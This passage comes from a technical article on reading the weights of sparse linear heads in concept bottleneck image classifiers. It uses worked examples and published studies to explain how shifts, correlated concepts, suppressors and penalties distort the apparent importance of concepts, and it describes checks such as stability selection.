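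| Shift | Orange | Lemon | Banana | Sum of absolute weights | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| minus the median (2) | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 4 |
| minus the mean (1.33) | 0.67 | 0.67 | −1.33 | 2.67 | 2.67 |

Friedman and colleagues proved that the L1 penalty is smallest when each concept's weights have a median of zero, and the squared penalty when they have a mean of zero. For a mixture of the two, the best shift lies between the mean and the median. In this example it is exactly the median for any α above two-thirds, including the usual 0.99. The fitted table therefore shows "NOT citrus fruit" for banana and nothing for orange or lemon. A reader might conclude that the model ignores citrus when it recognizes oranges.

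The number of classes determines how much this matters. In a head with 1,000 classes, a typical concept has a zero weight for nearly all of them, so the median is zero and each nonzero weight is relative to that large majority. With the seven classes of ISIC2018, a concept that applies to four of them can easily have negative weights on the other three. With two classes, weights of (2, 0), (1, −1) and (0, −2) have the same L1 penalty, and the small squared term of the elastic net selects (1, −1). The concept then counts as two nonzero weights, although it distinguishes only one pair of classes.

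#### When a positive weight lowers the probability

The effect of a small rise in a concept score on a class's probability depends on the weights of all the classes:

$$\frac{\partial \log P(c \mid x)}{\partial s_k} = w_{ck} - \sum_j P(j \mid x)\, w_{jk}$$

The sum is the average of the concept's weights, with each class counted in proportion to its current probability. If the weights on some concept are 0.5 for orange, 2 for lemon and 0 for banana, and the current probabilities are 30%, 60% and 10%, the average is 1.35. Subtracting it from orange's weight gives 0.5 − 1.35 = −0.85. Raising the concept score raises the orange score but lowers the probability of "orange", because the lemon score rises faster.

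*Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2018) studies this problem in models that add up a curve for each feature instead of a weighted score. It shows six versions of a three-class model with a single feature. In one version the curves for all three classes rise, and in another they all fall, yet all six make identical predictions.

Zhang and colleagues also examined a model trained on all 2011 births in the United States, with 12 classes: survival, the ten leading causes of infant death, and all other causes. The usual display shows each class relative to a base class, here survival, and in it the risk of nearly every cause of death appeared to fall as birth weight rose. A medical expert asked why the risks didn't differ more by cause. The differences became visible after Zhang and colleagues shifted the curves so that each one moved in the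 same direction as the average probability of its class. For example, the smallest babies had a lower probability of dying in accidents, presumably because other causes were so much more likely.

Their correction also applies to multiclass logistic regression, and so to a linear head. A simple version for a weight table is to average the formula above over the validation images and report the result beside each weight. The sign of this average shows whether a small rise in the concept score tends to raise or lower the class probability. Most zero weights get a nonzero average, so this works better as a supplement for a few classes than as a replacement for the sparse table.

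#### Reading differences

It is safest to read the difference between two classes' weights, because adding the same amount to every class's weight doesn't change it. For "citrus fruit", the difference between orange and banana is 2 in every row of the table above, so a rise of one standard deviation in the citrus score multiplies the odds of orange against banana by e², or about 7.4. The difference between orange and lemon is 0, so the citrus score doesn't help the model choose between them.

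A difference in weights compares only two classes. As the birth data show, a concept can raise a class's odds against one other class while lowering its overall probability. For a single image, the most useful comparison is usually with the class that has the second-highest probability, or with the correct class if the model made a mistake.

### Different weights, same predictions

The ImageNet bottleneck of Oikarinen and colleagues computes 4,505 concept scores linearly from 2,048 features, so the scores can vary in at most 2,048 independent ways. A class's weights can therefore move in at least 4,505 − 2,048 = 2,457 independent directions without changing its score on any image. This freedom is separate from the softmax shift and applies to each class independently. Tapli and colleagues reduce the concept layer and the head to a single matrix. The predictions depend only on that matrix,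 and many different heads give the same one.

A small case has two features and three concepts. Suppose the standardized scores for "a yellow color" and "an oval shape" are uncorrelated, and the score for a third concept, "a ripe look", always equals 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. These three sets of weights then give the same lemon score for every possible image:

| A yellow color | An oval shape | A ripe look | Sum of absolute weights |
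|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |

The rows always give the same predictions, so no amount of data can help choose between them. The L1 penalty selects the last row, and a reader of that table would see no sign that the model uses color or shape.

When α is below 1, the squared part of the penalty guarantees that only one weight table minimizes the objective. For the pure lasso with squared loss, *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (2012) proves that the solution is unique if the concepts whose slopes reach the penalty's threshold have linearly independent scores. Getting the same weights from repeated runs is therefore a good sign that the solver has converged, but it isn't evidence that only those weights fit the data well.

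The problem is worst for dense heads. If any 2,048 of the ImageNet concept directions are linearly independent, changing a class's weights without changing its scores requires altering at least 2,049 of them. Any exact equivalent of a class with 35 nonzero weights would then have more than 2,000, so no other short list would reproduce the scores exactly, although one might come very close. The Places365 model has 2,202 concepts and 2,048 features, so its weights can change in at least 154 independent directions without changing the scores. The CUB model has only 211 concepts for 512 features, so its number of concepts does not cause this problem.

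Having too many concepts also makes it hard to hold the other scores fixed. In the ImageNet model, one score generally cannot change unless others do, so no photograph could produce the change a weight describes, in which only one score moves. A user can make that change only by overwriting the score by hand.

Even in a small model, different weights can give the same predictions if the scores follow a fixed rule. *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026) presents a bottleneck for recognizing pain in sheep from their faces, in which the scores for the possible states of each facial region sum to one. Adding 1 to the weights of all the states in a region therefore adds 1 to the class score, and lowering the bias by 1 cancels the change, so only the differences between the weights within a region are informative.

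### What a short chart leaves out

Most charts show only part of the weight table. The class diagrams of Oikarinen and colleagues omit weights with an absolute value of 0.05 or less, and those of De Santis and colleagues omit weights up to 0.1. An omitted weight can still matter on some images. When a rare concept has a standardized score of 10 on an image, a weight of 0.05 adds 0.5 to the class's logit.

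Srivastava and colleagues ran a pruning test on CUB that kept only each class's five largest weights. Pruning changed 49.21% of the label-free model's predictions, 81.40% of those of LaBo (the *Language in a Bottle* model) and 98.34% of LM4CV's, all fitted without an NEC limit. It changed only 0.12% of VLG-CBM's predictions at an NEC of 5. That figure was almost certain to be low, because a head with an average of five nonzero weights per class has little left to remove. It shows that the short list is nearly complete, but not that its concepts are better. The test's percentages also don't apply directly to charts for single images, which select concepts by contribution rather than by weight.

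Image charts can be just as incomplete. For one bird photograph, the five largest contributions in the label-free model add up to 7.10, and all the others to 4.22. In LaBo, the top five contribute about 0.02 each, and the rest contribute 41.25 in total. In LM4CV, four of the five concepts shown add up to 376, while the concepts not shown subtract 171.5. Srivastava and colleagues include a bar for the sum of the other concepts, which every chart should have. But a small sum doesn't prove the hidden concepts are unimportant, since large positive and negative contributions may cancel out.

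Short lists remain common in evaluations too. *CBX-Bench* (2026) has multimodal language models rate CBM explanations from 1 to 9, based on the image, the predicted class and five top concepts with normalized weights. One criterion is whether the weights are plausible, but even if they are, the listed concepts may account for only a small part of the prediction.

### Why zero does not mean irrelevant

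A zero weight means the concept's score does not enter that class's sum. The concept can still affect the class's probability through the other classes, as citrus does for oranges in the table with weights 0, 0 and −2. A concept can also get a zero weight because its effect, though real, was too small to overcome the penalty.

Rare concepts are especially likely to get a zero. Larsson and Wallin analyzed yes/no features under the lasso and found that the share of ones directly affects the estimates, even when the features are uncorrelated. Suppose the presence of each of three concepts truly raises a numerical target by 1, there is no noise, and λ is 0.1:

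| Share of images with the concept | Standard deviation | Standardized weight without penalty | Standardized weight with penalty | Estimated effect of presence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.67 |
| 1% | 0.0995 | 0.0995 | 0 | 0 |

All three concepts have the same effect when they are present, but the rarest one gets a weight of zero. This calculation uses squared loss, though Larsson and Wallin found the same pattern in experiments with a much wider range of data. The pattern is a serious concern for a medical classifier, because a decisive clinical sign may appear in very few images.

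Dividing each yes/no feature by its variance instead of its standard deviation removes this bias under the lasso, but makes the estimates for rare features noisier. All three concepts in the example would get an estimated effect of 0.90. No scaling removes the bias under the elastic net, so Larsson and Wallin adjust the penalty for each feature instead, which glmnet allows.

Their tests on real data show how much a zero can depend on such choices. On a chemical dataset called triazines, they fitted a lasso to standardized features and listed the five largest coefficients. When they instead divided each feature by its largest absolute value, all five coefficients became zero, even though λ was chosen by cross-validation both times. An accurate description of a zero weight therefore includes the class, the scaling and the penalty. The zero means only that this head does not add the concept's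 score to that class.

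## How correlated concepts distort the weights

If two concept scores rise and fall together across the training images, few images score high on one and low on the other, so the split between their weights depends heavily on the penalty and on small chance variations in the data.

Squared loss on a numerical target makes this easy to calculate. Let $C_{kl}$ be the correlation between the standardized scores of concepts $k$ and $l$, and $b_k$ the covariance of concept $k$'s score with the target. Write $\lambda_1$ for the cost on absolute weights (λα in the elastic-net formula) and $\lambda_2$ for the cost on squared weights, λ(1 − α). At the solution, every concept with a nonzero weight satisfies

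$$b_k - \sum_l C_{kl}\, w_l = \lambda_1\, \text{sign}(w_k) + \lambda_2\, w_k$$

The left side is the concept's covariance with the part of the target that the head has not explained. For a concept with zero weight, this covariance is at most $\lambda_1$ in absolute value.

### Near-duplicates

Suppose a bird classifier has scores for "a yellow belly" and "yellow underparts" that correlate at 0.95. The belly score correlates at 0.60 with the class and the underparts score at 0.58. With an L1 cost of 0.05 and no squared cost, the condition gives two equations:

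$$w_1 + 0.95\, w_2 = 0.55, \qquad 0.95\, w_1 + w_2 = 0.53$$

The solution is about 0.48 for the belly and 0.08 for the underparts. The belly concept predicts the class only 3% better than the underparts concept but gets six times the weight. If the 0.58 falls to 0.57, the weights become 0.55 and 0, and a reader would conclude that yellow underparts don't matter. The outputs of the two heads correlate at 0.999, so comparing their accuracy would not reveal the difference.

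Sampling error alone can cause such a change. If all the scores are normally distributed, the gap between the two class correlations has a standard error of about 0.01 with 650 training images. Another sample could easily give the underparts the higher correlation, and the two weights would then swap.

Subtracting one equation from the other shows where the instability comes from. With ρ for the correlation between the two scores, and as long as both weights are positive,

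$$w_1 - w_2 = \frac{b_1 - b_2}{1 - \rho + \lambda_2}$$

Without a squared penalty, the denominator is 0.05, so a difference of 0.02 between the concepts becomes a difference of 0.40 between their weights.

#### The grouping effect

The squared penalty increases the denominator and so brings the weights closer together. Zou and Hastie designed the elastic net partly for this reason, with genetic data in mind (*Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, 2005). Such data often have thousands of genes and fewer than 100 samples, and genes on the same biological pathway can be highly correlated. The lasso tends to pick one gene from such a group somewhat arbitrarily, whereas a biologist would want the whole group.

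Zou and Hastie say that a method has the grouping effect if it gives highly correlated variables nearly equal weights, apart from a change of sign when the correlation is negative. They proved that any squared penalty, however small, gives two identical variables exactly equal weights. The lasso has no unique solution for two identical variables, because every way of dividing the total weight between them gives the same fit and the same penalty.

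For variables that are only similar, they proved an upper limit on the difference between two weights of the same sign. For a target with unit variance, their argument gives

$$|w_1 - w_2| \le \frac{\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}{\lambda_2}$$

Zhou (2013), in *On grouping effect of elastic net*, showed that the same bound holds when the signs differ. The bound guarantees that the weights become equal as ρ approaches 1, but it is very loose at ordinary correlations. With ρ = 0.95 and $\lambda_2$ = 0.05, it allows a difference of up to 6.3, while the actual difference in the bird example is 0.20.

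The exact solutions are more useful. The L1 cost is 0.05 in every row:

| α | Squared cost $\lambda_2$ | A yellow belly | Yellow underparts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lasso) | 0 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.0005 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.0056 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.0125 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

The α of 0.99 that most CBM builders use makes almost no difference here. Its squared penalty is a hundredth of 1 − ρ, so it would noticeably even out the weights only for scores that correlate at about 0.999 or more. An equal mix of the absolute and squared penalties still leaves one weight at twice the other. Under cross-entropy, the curvature of the loss multiplies the 1 − ρ term. That curvature is small for a rare class, so the squared penalty can matter more in a head with many classes than it does in this table.

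A larger penalty on the squared weights also shrinks every weight. Zou and Hastie call the plain combined penalty "naïve" because it shrinks the weights twice, once through each part, and they found that it predicted poorly unless it was close to ridge regression or the lasso. They therefore multiply the fitted weights by 1 + $\lambda_2$, which turns 0.37 and 0.17 into 0.39 and 0.18. These are the weights the lasso would give if the two scores correlated at 0.95/1.05, or about 0.90. GLM-SAGA applies the penalty without this correction.

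The sum of the two weights is much more stable than either weight. It is 0.55 for the lasso, whether or not the underparts concept drops out, and 0.54 for the equal mix. A reader who finds several near-duplicates can therefore add their weights and treat them as a single concept, here "yellow below". In a label-free bottleneck, the reader has to find the near-duplicates from the scores, because the duplicate filter compares only the wording of the phrases.

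### A broad concept that enters first

Correlation can also cause a sparse classifier to include a concept that adds nothing. Suppose the target for a class of ducks is the sum of two independent standardized scores, "webbed feet" and "flat bill", plus noise, so both true weights are 1. A third concept, "waterfowl", correlates at 0.6 with each of them but has no effect of its own.

The covariance with the target is 1 for webbed feet, 1 for the bill, and 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for waterfowl. As the penalty falls from a high value, waterfowl enters first because it has the largest covariance, even though it is irrelevant.

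| L1 cost | Webbed feet | Flat bill | Waterfowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.07 |

Below a penalty of 0.7, the waterfowl weight is 5/7 of the penalty, so it reaches zero only when the penalty is zero. More training images would not correct these weights, because they come from the exact correlations, with no sampling error. The sparsest classifiers are the most misleading, because at a penalty of 0.7 or more, "waterfowl" is the only concept they use.

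Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, trace this behavior to shrinkage. The penalty shrinks the weights of the relevant concepts below their true values, leaving part of their effect unexplained. An irrelevant concept that correlates with them can then explain some of that remaining effect.

#### The irrepresentable condition

Zhao and Yu worked out when the lasso avoids this mistake. Take an irrelevant concept $k$ and regress its score on the scores of the relevant concepts. Let $\gamma_{kj}$ be the resulting coefficients and $w_j$ the true weights. The irrepresentable condition requires, for every irrelevant concept,

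$$\Big|\sum_{j} \gamma_{kj}\, \text{sign}(w_j)\Big| < 1$$

In matrix form, the coefficients are $C_{21}C_{11}^{-1}$, where $C_{11}$ contains the correlations among the relevant concepts and $C_{21}$ contains the correlations between irrelevant and relevant concepts. For waterfowl, the sum is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so the condition fails.

Suppose the number of concepts is fixed and the number of images grows. If every sum stays below 1 by some margin, then with a suitable penalty, the probability that the lasso selects exactly the right concepts with the right signs approaches 1. If the condition fails, that probability does not approach 1, even with the best penalty for each sample.

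The signs of the true weights matter as much as the correlations. In a simulation with 1,000 observations, Zhao and Yu built an irrelevant variable by adding two-thirds of each of two relevant variables plus noise. When the relevant variables had true weights of 2 and 3, the lasso selected the irrelevant variable first and never dropped it. When the weights were −2 and 3, the two-thirds coefficients canceled out, and a suitable penalty set the irrelevant variable's weight to zero. Likewise, "waterfowl" would cause no trouble for a class that has webbed feet but no flat bill.

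The condition becomes harder to meet as more concepts are relevant. If a class depends positively on five independent concepts, a broad concept that correlates at 0.2 with each is enough to violate it. Zhao and Yu also show that, with q relevant concepts, the condition holds if every correlation in the vocabulary stays below a limit slightly under 1/(2q − 1). This limit is about 0.11 for five relevant concepts and 0.017 for 30. Real vocabularies are unlikely to meet such limits, although the condition can still hold when they don't.

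They tested the condition on 1,000 random correlation matrices for each setting. It held for 83% of the matrices when four of 32 variables were relevant and for 22% when eight were. It never held when 64 of 256 variables were relevant. In another simulation, with five of 32 variables relevant, the lasso almost always found the right model when the sum was below about 0.8 and rarely did when it was above 1.3.

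Concept scores correlate systematically, and label-free vocabularies may be worse than these matrices in one respect, because they include broader categories. The prompts of Oikarinen and colleagues ask for such categories, for example "waterfowl" for a duck, and a broader category tends to correlate positively with many features of its members.

When the penalty is below 0.7, all three concepts are in the duck model, and with enough data an unpenalized refit returns weights close to 1, 1 and 0. If the builder's limit on the number of concepts stops the path while waterfowl is the only one in the model, the refit raises its weight to 1.2. Zhao and Yu mention a similar two-stage remedy from earlier work, which uses the lasso for a first selection and then searches for the best subset.

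Waterfowl is the best single concept available, so using it in the one-concept head is correct for prediction. It would be wrong, though, to conclude that the feet and the bill do not distinguish ducks. The theory also assumes that a short list of concepts truly generates the class. For most image classes, nobody knows such a list or whether one exists, so a builder cannot verify this assumption directly.

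### Suppressors

A suppressor, like age in the earlier blood-pressure example, can get a large weight without any relation to the class. Suppose the "yellow color" score for a photograph responds both to the yellow of a lemon and to warm light, while the "warm lighting" score responds only to the light. Lemons appear in warm light no more often than other objects. Write $s$ for the signal, the part of the yellow score that depends on the class, and $d$ for the distractor, the effect of the light. If $s$ and $d$ are independent,

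$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d, \qquad x_1 - x_2 = s$$

The ideal weights are therefore 1 for yellow color and −1 for warm lighting. The head subtracts the lighting score to remove the lighting's contribution to the yellow score. A chart would show this negative weight as "NOT warm lighting" for "lemon", and a reader might mistakenly infer that the lemons in the dataset were photographed in daylight. Haufe and colleagues list lighting and weather among the possible suppressors in image classification.

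If $s$ and $d$ both have unit variance, the yellow score has a standard deviation of √2, and the ideal weights on standardized scores are 1.41 and −1. The next table shows the results with an L1 penalty added. For the accuracies, $s$ is 1 for lemons and −1 for other objects, the two groups are equally common, and $d$ is normally distributed.

| L1 cost | A yellow color | Warm lighting | Accuracy |
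|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | −1.00 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 1.07 | −0.66 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.73 | −0.32 | 99.5% |
| 0.25 | 0.56 | −0.15 | 94% |
| 0.3 | 0.41 | 0 | 84% |

The lighting weight reaches zero at a penalty of about 0.29, and the head then no longer corrects for the light. A builder who chooses the penalty by validation accuracy would rightly keep the suppressor.

Weaker suppressors drop out sooner as the L1 penalty increases. If the informative score correlates at $r$ with the class and at ρ with the suppressor (both positive), the suppressor stays in the model only while the penalty is below ρr/(1 + ρ). For r = 0.5 and ρ = 0.3, that limit is about 0.12, while the informative score stays in until the penalty reaches 0.5. Very sparse heads therefore contain fewer suppressors. But as Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) point out in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with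 suppressor variables*, sparsity doesn't rule suppressors out, because the best predictions may require them.

The standard demonstration comes from brain imaging. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013), Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues simulated two measurement channels with correlated noise under two conditions. The first channel averaged 1.5 in one condition and −1.5 in the other, while the second had the same average in both. The first channel had a correlation of 0.83 with the condition, the second 0.04, and the best linear combination of the two 0.92. That combination gave the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights could cut in the wrong place.

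Standardizing changes these proportions. With two standardized scores and no penalty, the suppressor's weight is the other weight multiplied by minus their correlation, so it is always the smaller of the two in absolute value. In the brain example it would be 0.43 times the size of the informative channel's weight. This limit need not hold with more concepts, because one suppressor can remove a distractor from several scores at once. If two informative scores contain the same distractor and the class depends on both signals, the standardized weights are 1.41, 1.41 and −2, so the suppressor's weight is the largest in absolute value.

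### The activation pattern

Haufe and colleagues propose a way to recover the missing information about association. A classifier is a backward model, in their terms, because it computes the quantity of interest from the measurements. A forward model describes how the measurements depend on that quantity. To convert a linear head, take its output for a class, $z = \sum_k w_k x_k$, and predict each concept score from it:

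$$x_k = a_k z + \text{error}$$

Least squares gives $a_k = \text{Cov}(x_k, z)/\text{Var}(z)$. Because $z$ is a weighted sum of the scores, its covariance with score $k$ is $\sum_l \Sigma_{kl} w_l$, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the scores. The whole list of coefficients, called the activation pattern, is therefore

$$a = \frac{\Sigma w}{w^\top \Sigma w}$$

For the unstandardized lemon scores, the denominator is 1 and the pattern is

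$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Yellow color gets 1 and warm lighting gets 0. In the brain example, the pattern is also proportional to (1, 0).

The pattern shows which concept scores rise and fall with the class score across images. If the scores are standardized, each concept's entry in the pattern is proportional to its correlation with the class score, so a builder can compute the pattern from validation images without forming a matrix. Like the weights, the pattern is safest to read for the difference between two classes.

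The next table compares the weights with the pattern (here the covariance of each standardized score with the output) in all three examples:

| Example | Concept | Weight | Covariance with output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicates, L1 cost 0.05 | a yellow belly | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| | yellow underparts | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| Broad concept, L1 cost 0.3 | webbed feet | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| | flat bill | 0.57 | 0.70 |
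| | waterfowl | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| Suppressor, no penalty | a yellow color | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| | warm lighting | −1.00 | 0 |

The pattern gives the near-duplicates almost equal values and removes the suppressor, but it ranks "waterfowl" highest. This ranking correctly reflects association, since "waterfowl" goes with the class more closely than either feature does, but it would be wrong to read it as showing which concepts make something a duck. The pattern is also not a sparse explanation, because it gives nonzero values to most concepts in the vocabulary, including those with zero weight in the head.

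An L1 penalty can give a suppressor a nonzero covariance with the head's output. At a penalty of 0.2, the lemon head subtracts too little of the lighting score, so its output still varies with the light, and the covariance for warm lighting is 0.20 instead of 0. Using the true class in place of the output would give exactly 0, but Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) point out in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* that this would explain the task and not the model. Both covariances are useful for auditing a sparse head. In the lemon example, they would show that light has nothing to do with being a lemon but that the head's output still depends on it somewhat.

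#### Is a suppressor's weight wrong?

The weight of −1 does accurately describe the model's computation, since raising the lighting score while leaving the yellow score alone lowers the output. Wilming, Budding and colleagues accept that nonzero weights show which features influence a linear model's decisions, but they would call a feature important only if it is also statistically related to the target.

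Removing a concept's scores or shuffling them can make a suppressor look important, just as its weight does. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for several explanation methods in a two-feature problem. They showed that removing the suppressor or shuffling its values increased the error whenever the features were correlated. In the unpenalized lemon example, setting the lighting weight to zero cuts accuracy from 100% to 84%, and shuffling the lighting scores between images cuts it to 76%. Such a drop confirms that the head relies on the score, but it can't show that the concept is related to the class.

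The two positions describe different changes. If a user manually raises the lighting score by one unit, the output falls by one. If a photographer turns up the warm light, both raw scores rise together and the output stays the same. The weight is what someone correcting scores by hand needs, but finding out whether lighting affects the classifier requires knowing how all the scores respond to it. Haufe and colleagues raise the same issue for a hiring model, where a nonzero weight on a protected attribute may serve to remove that attribute's influence from the output.

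### Correlation in trained concept models

So far each score has measured the concept it is named after, apart from the light in the lemon example. In practice, correlated concepts can also change what a concept layer learns. *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* (Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher, 2023) examines this in models trained on human concept labels. Among the 112 bird attributes commonly used with CUB, the most correlated pairs include blue forehead with blue crown, and yellow underparts with yellow belly. Of the 5,095 pairs the paper evaluates, 119 have labels that correlate at 0.6 or more.

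For each pair of concepts, the researchers compared accuracy on images where both were present or both absent with accuracy on images where only one was present. A detector that recognizes its own concept should do equally well on both groups. On CUB, accuracy on images with only one of the concepts fell as the correlation rose, which suggests that the model was partly using one concept to predict the other. In one photograph, the model still confidently detected features of the bill after the researchers erased the bill, and two of those detections remained after they removed the whole head.

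Heidemann and colleagues ran a cleaner test with computer-generated images, each containing two to four of six shapes. They trained a network to detect each shape and tested it on images without correlations between shapes. In the training sets below, two of the shapes always appeared together or not at all.

| Pair | Accuracy on the first | Accuracy on the second | Lowest accuracy on another shape |
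|---|---|---|---|
| torus and icosphere | 99.5% | 43.1% | 82.3% (sphere) |
| cube and torus | 44.0% | 100.0% | 77.2% (cylinder) |
| cube and sphere | 66.1% | 78.4% | 97.6% (cylinder) |
| cone and icosphere | 87.1% | 57.8% | 95.1% (sphere) |

The network often learned the more distinctive shape and used it in place of the other. Less extreme correlations also reduced accuracy. With all the training data, accuracy on the icosphere (a ball made of flat faces) began to fall when its correlation with the torus reached about 0.9, and with less data it began to fall at lower correlations. An ordinary test set did not reveal the problem because it has the same correlations as the training set.

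In a head built on such scores, "torus" and "icosphere" would be near-duplicates, because both would measure the torus. A large weight on "icosphere" would then show that the class depends on a torus. Neither the elastic net nor the activation pattern could correct this, because both use the scores as they are.

Correlated concepts also affect label-free bottlenecks. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) covered parts of bird photographs and measured how much the concept predictions changed. Covering the part that a concept describes should change its prediction much more than covering another part. For a standard CBM on CUB, the average change was 0.113 when the described part was covered and 0.107 when another part was. For a label-free CBM, the averages were 0.053 and 0.052. The predicted tail color, for example, could stay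 the same with the tail covered, presumably because the model inferred it from the body or head. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the standard model separated the two cases somewhat better, at 0.144 and 0.095.

These changes may be small because a detector relies on neighboring parts, or because it relies on the species' overall appearance, which masking one part hardly alters. Either way, a weight on "tail color" doesn't show that the classifier uses the tail itself. Raman and colleagues found that predictions depended less on unrelated concepts when the training images contained more combinations of concepts.

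The relations between learned concepts can also vary from one training run to the next. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024), in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, compared the vectors that different methods learn for each concept. On CUB, the concepts with the most similar vectors often differed between runs. This happened both with directions fitted to separate images with a concept from images without it, and with models that learn an embedding for each concept. In a simpler test, every handwritten digit had its own color, so each digit's vector should have been closest to the vector for its color. This was true for all concepts with the fitted directions, but not for 13% of concepts with the embedding model. Retraining a concept layer may therefore change which scores act as near-duplicates, and so change the head's weights.

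Heidemann and colleagues tried two remedies on the shapes. Training a separate network for each concept largely protected accuracy on the shapes outside the correlated pair. When the cube and torus were correlated, for example, accuracy on the cylinder rose by 21 points. Separate networks did not reliably restore accuracy on the correlated pair itself, so the researchers also tried giving more weight in the loss to images containing only one of the two shapes. This raised accuracy on the icosphere from 93.4% to 97.0% when its correlation with the torus was 0.88, and from 71.9% to 80.6% when the correlation was 0.94. The weighting method needs concept labels and at least some images that contain only one of the two concepts, and the researchers tested it with only one correlated pair at a time.

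*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) adjusts the concept directions of a trained network, using a loss term that pushes them toward right angles while keeping each one aligned with its concept. In tests on celebrity faces and synthetic birds, this made it easier to add or remove one concept without affecting another. The benefit for a sparse head is less certain, because perpendicular directions don't guarantee uncorrelated scores. The correlation also depends on how the backbone's features vary together, and if two concepts tend to appear together in the images, accurate scores for them have to correlate.

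## Checking a reading before relying on it

A reading of the weights is a claim such as "this model recognizes goldfinches mainly by a yellow belly". The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most effort, and each tests a different part of the claim. They assume that the claim is based on differences between classes and that the real concepts have already outperformed random concepts at the sparsity in use.

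### Refit on parts of the data

The cheapest check is to see whether the same concepts come back when the training images change. Stability selection, which the statisticians Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann introduced in 2010, does this systematically:

1. Draw a random half of the training images, without replacement.
2. Fit the head at every λ in a chosen range, and record which concepts have a nonzero weight for the class.
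3. Repeat about 100 times with new random halves.
4. For each concept and each λ, compute the share of fits that selected the concept. Keep the concept if its highest share reaches a threshold θ, usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

The procedure comes with a limit on mistakes. Let K be the number of concepts in the vocabulary, q the average number that a half-sample selects anywhere in the λ range, and V the number of irrelevant concepts that the procedure keeps. Then

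$$E(V) \le \frac{q^2}{(2\theta - 1)\,K}$$

The bound holds if the fit treats all irrelevant concepts alike and does no worse than random guessing. One half-sample then selects a given irrelevant concept with probability at most q/K, and two halves that share no images both select it with probability at most (q/K)². A concept with a selection share of θ must be selected by both halves in at least a fraction 2θ − 1 of the pairs, and the chance of that for an irrelevant concept is at most (q/K)²/(2θ − 1). Summing this over at most K irrelevant concepts gives the bound.

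At θ = 0.9, the bound for the 211 concepts of the label-free CUB model is 1.0 when q = 13 but 5.3 when q = 30. For the 4,505 ImageNet concepts, it is only 0.25 when q = 30. With a small vocabulary, the builder therefore has to restrict λ to values that give quite sparse heads to get a useful guarantee.

Concept scores probably violate the assumption that the fit treats irrelevant concepts alike. In the duck example, nearly every half-sample would select the irrelevant concept "waterfowl" at a high penalty. Varying the penalty λ gives a better warning here. Once the feet and the bill had entered the model, the weight of "waterfowl" shrank as λ fell, while their weights grew. A concept whose weight shrinks as the penalty weakens is often standing in for other concepts.

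Near-duplicate concepts can make a consistently used feature look unstable. If half the fits select "a yellow belly" and the other half "yellow underparts", neither concept reaches a selection-frequency threshold of 0.9, although every fit uses yellow on the lower body. Counting how often a fit selects at least one concept from a correlated group, as well as how often it selects each concept, helps detect this.

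Refitting on bootstrap samples, which draw as many images as the original set but with replacement, is better suited to showing how much a weight's size and sign vary. The penalty shrinks the weight in every refit, so the spread is not a confidence interval for the true weight. Sampling within each class makes sense when classes are small, like the species in CUB. If the concept layer stays fixed, the refits don't show how much the concept scores would change if that layer were retrained.

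### Regenerate the concept list

A language model can produce a different label-free vocabulary if asked again. When Oikarinen and colleagues asked GPT-3 for a new ImageNet list and repeated the filtering, they got 4,380 concepts instead of 4,523. Accuracy was 71.89%, compared with an average of 71.95% for the original list, but the explanations changed much more. They show two random images for which the two models used noticeably different concepts and weights. For one image, "wipes" and "toiletries" mattered in both models but made different contributions.

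Two images are too few to show how often this happens, but they show that stable accuracy does not guarantee stable explanations. A builder can measure the change by running both models on the same images and matching concepts whose scores correlate highly, even if their names differ. If a reading holds under only one wording of the concepts, it reflects that vocabulary more than the class.

Another option is to let the vocabulary vary during fitting. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (*Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, 2024) start with a short list of concepts and repeatedly try to replace one of them. A language model proposes replacements from a summary of half the data, and the other half determines the probability of accepting one. This produces a collection of small models, and the share containing a concept measures confidence in it. In a model of hospital readmission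 after heart failure, "history of drug use" appeared in 76% of the sampled models and "substance dependence" in 6%. The two overlap so much that, as with the near-duplicates, their separate shares are little help in deciding which wording is right.

### Look for equally good models

Several models may predict equally well even when the data and vocabulary are fixed. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001 (Rudin, 2025, *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*). Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores, replied to Breiman that all his own models with 27 to 36 characteristics had performed equally well on test data.

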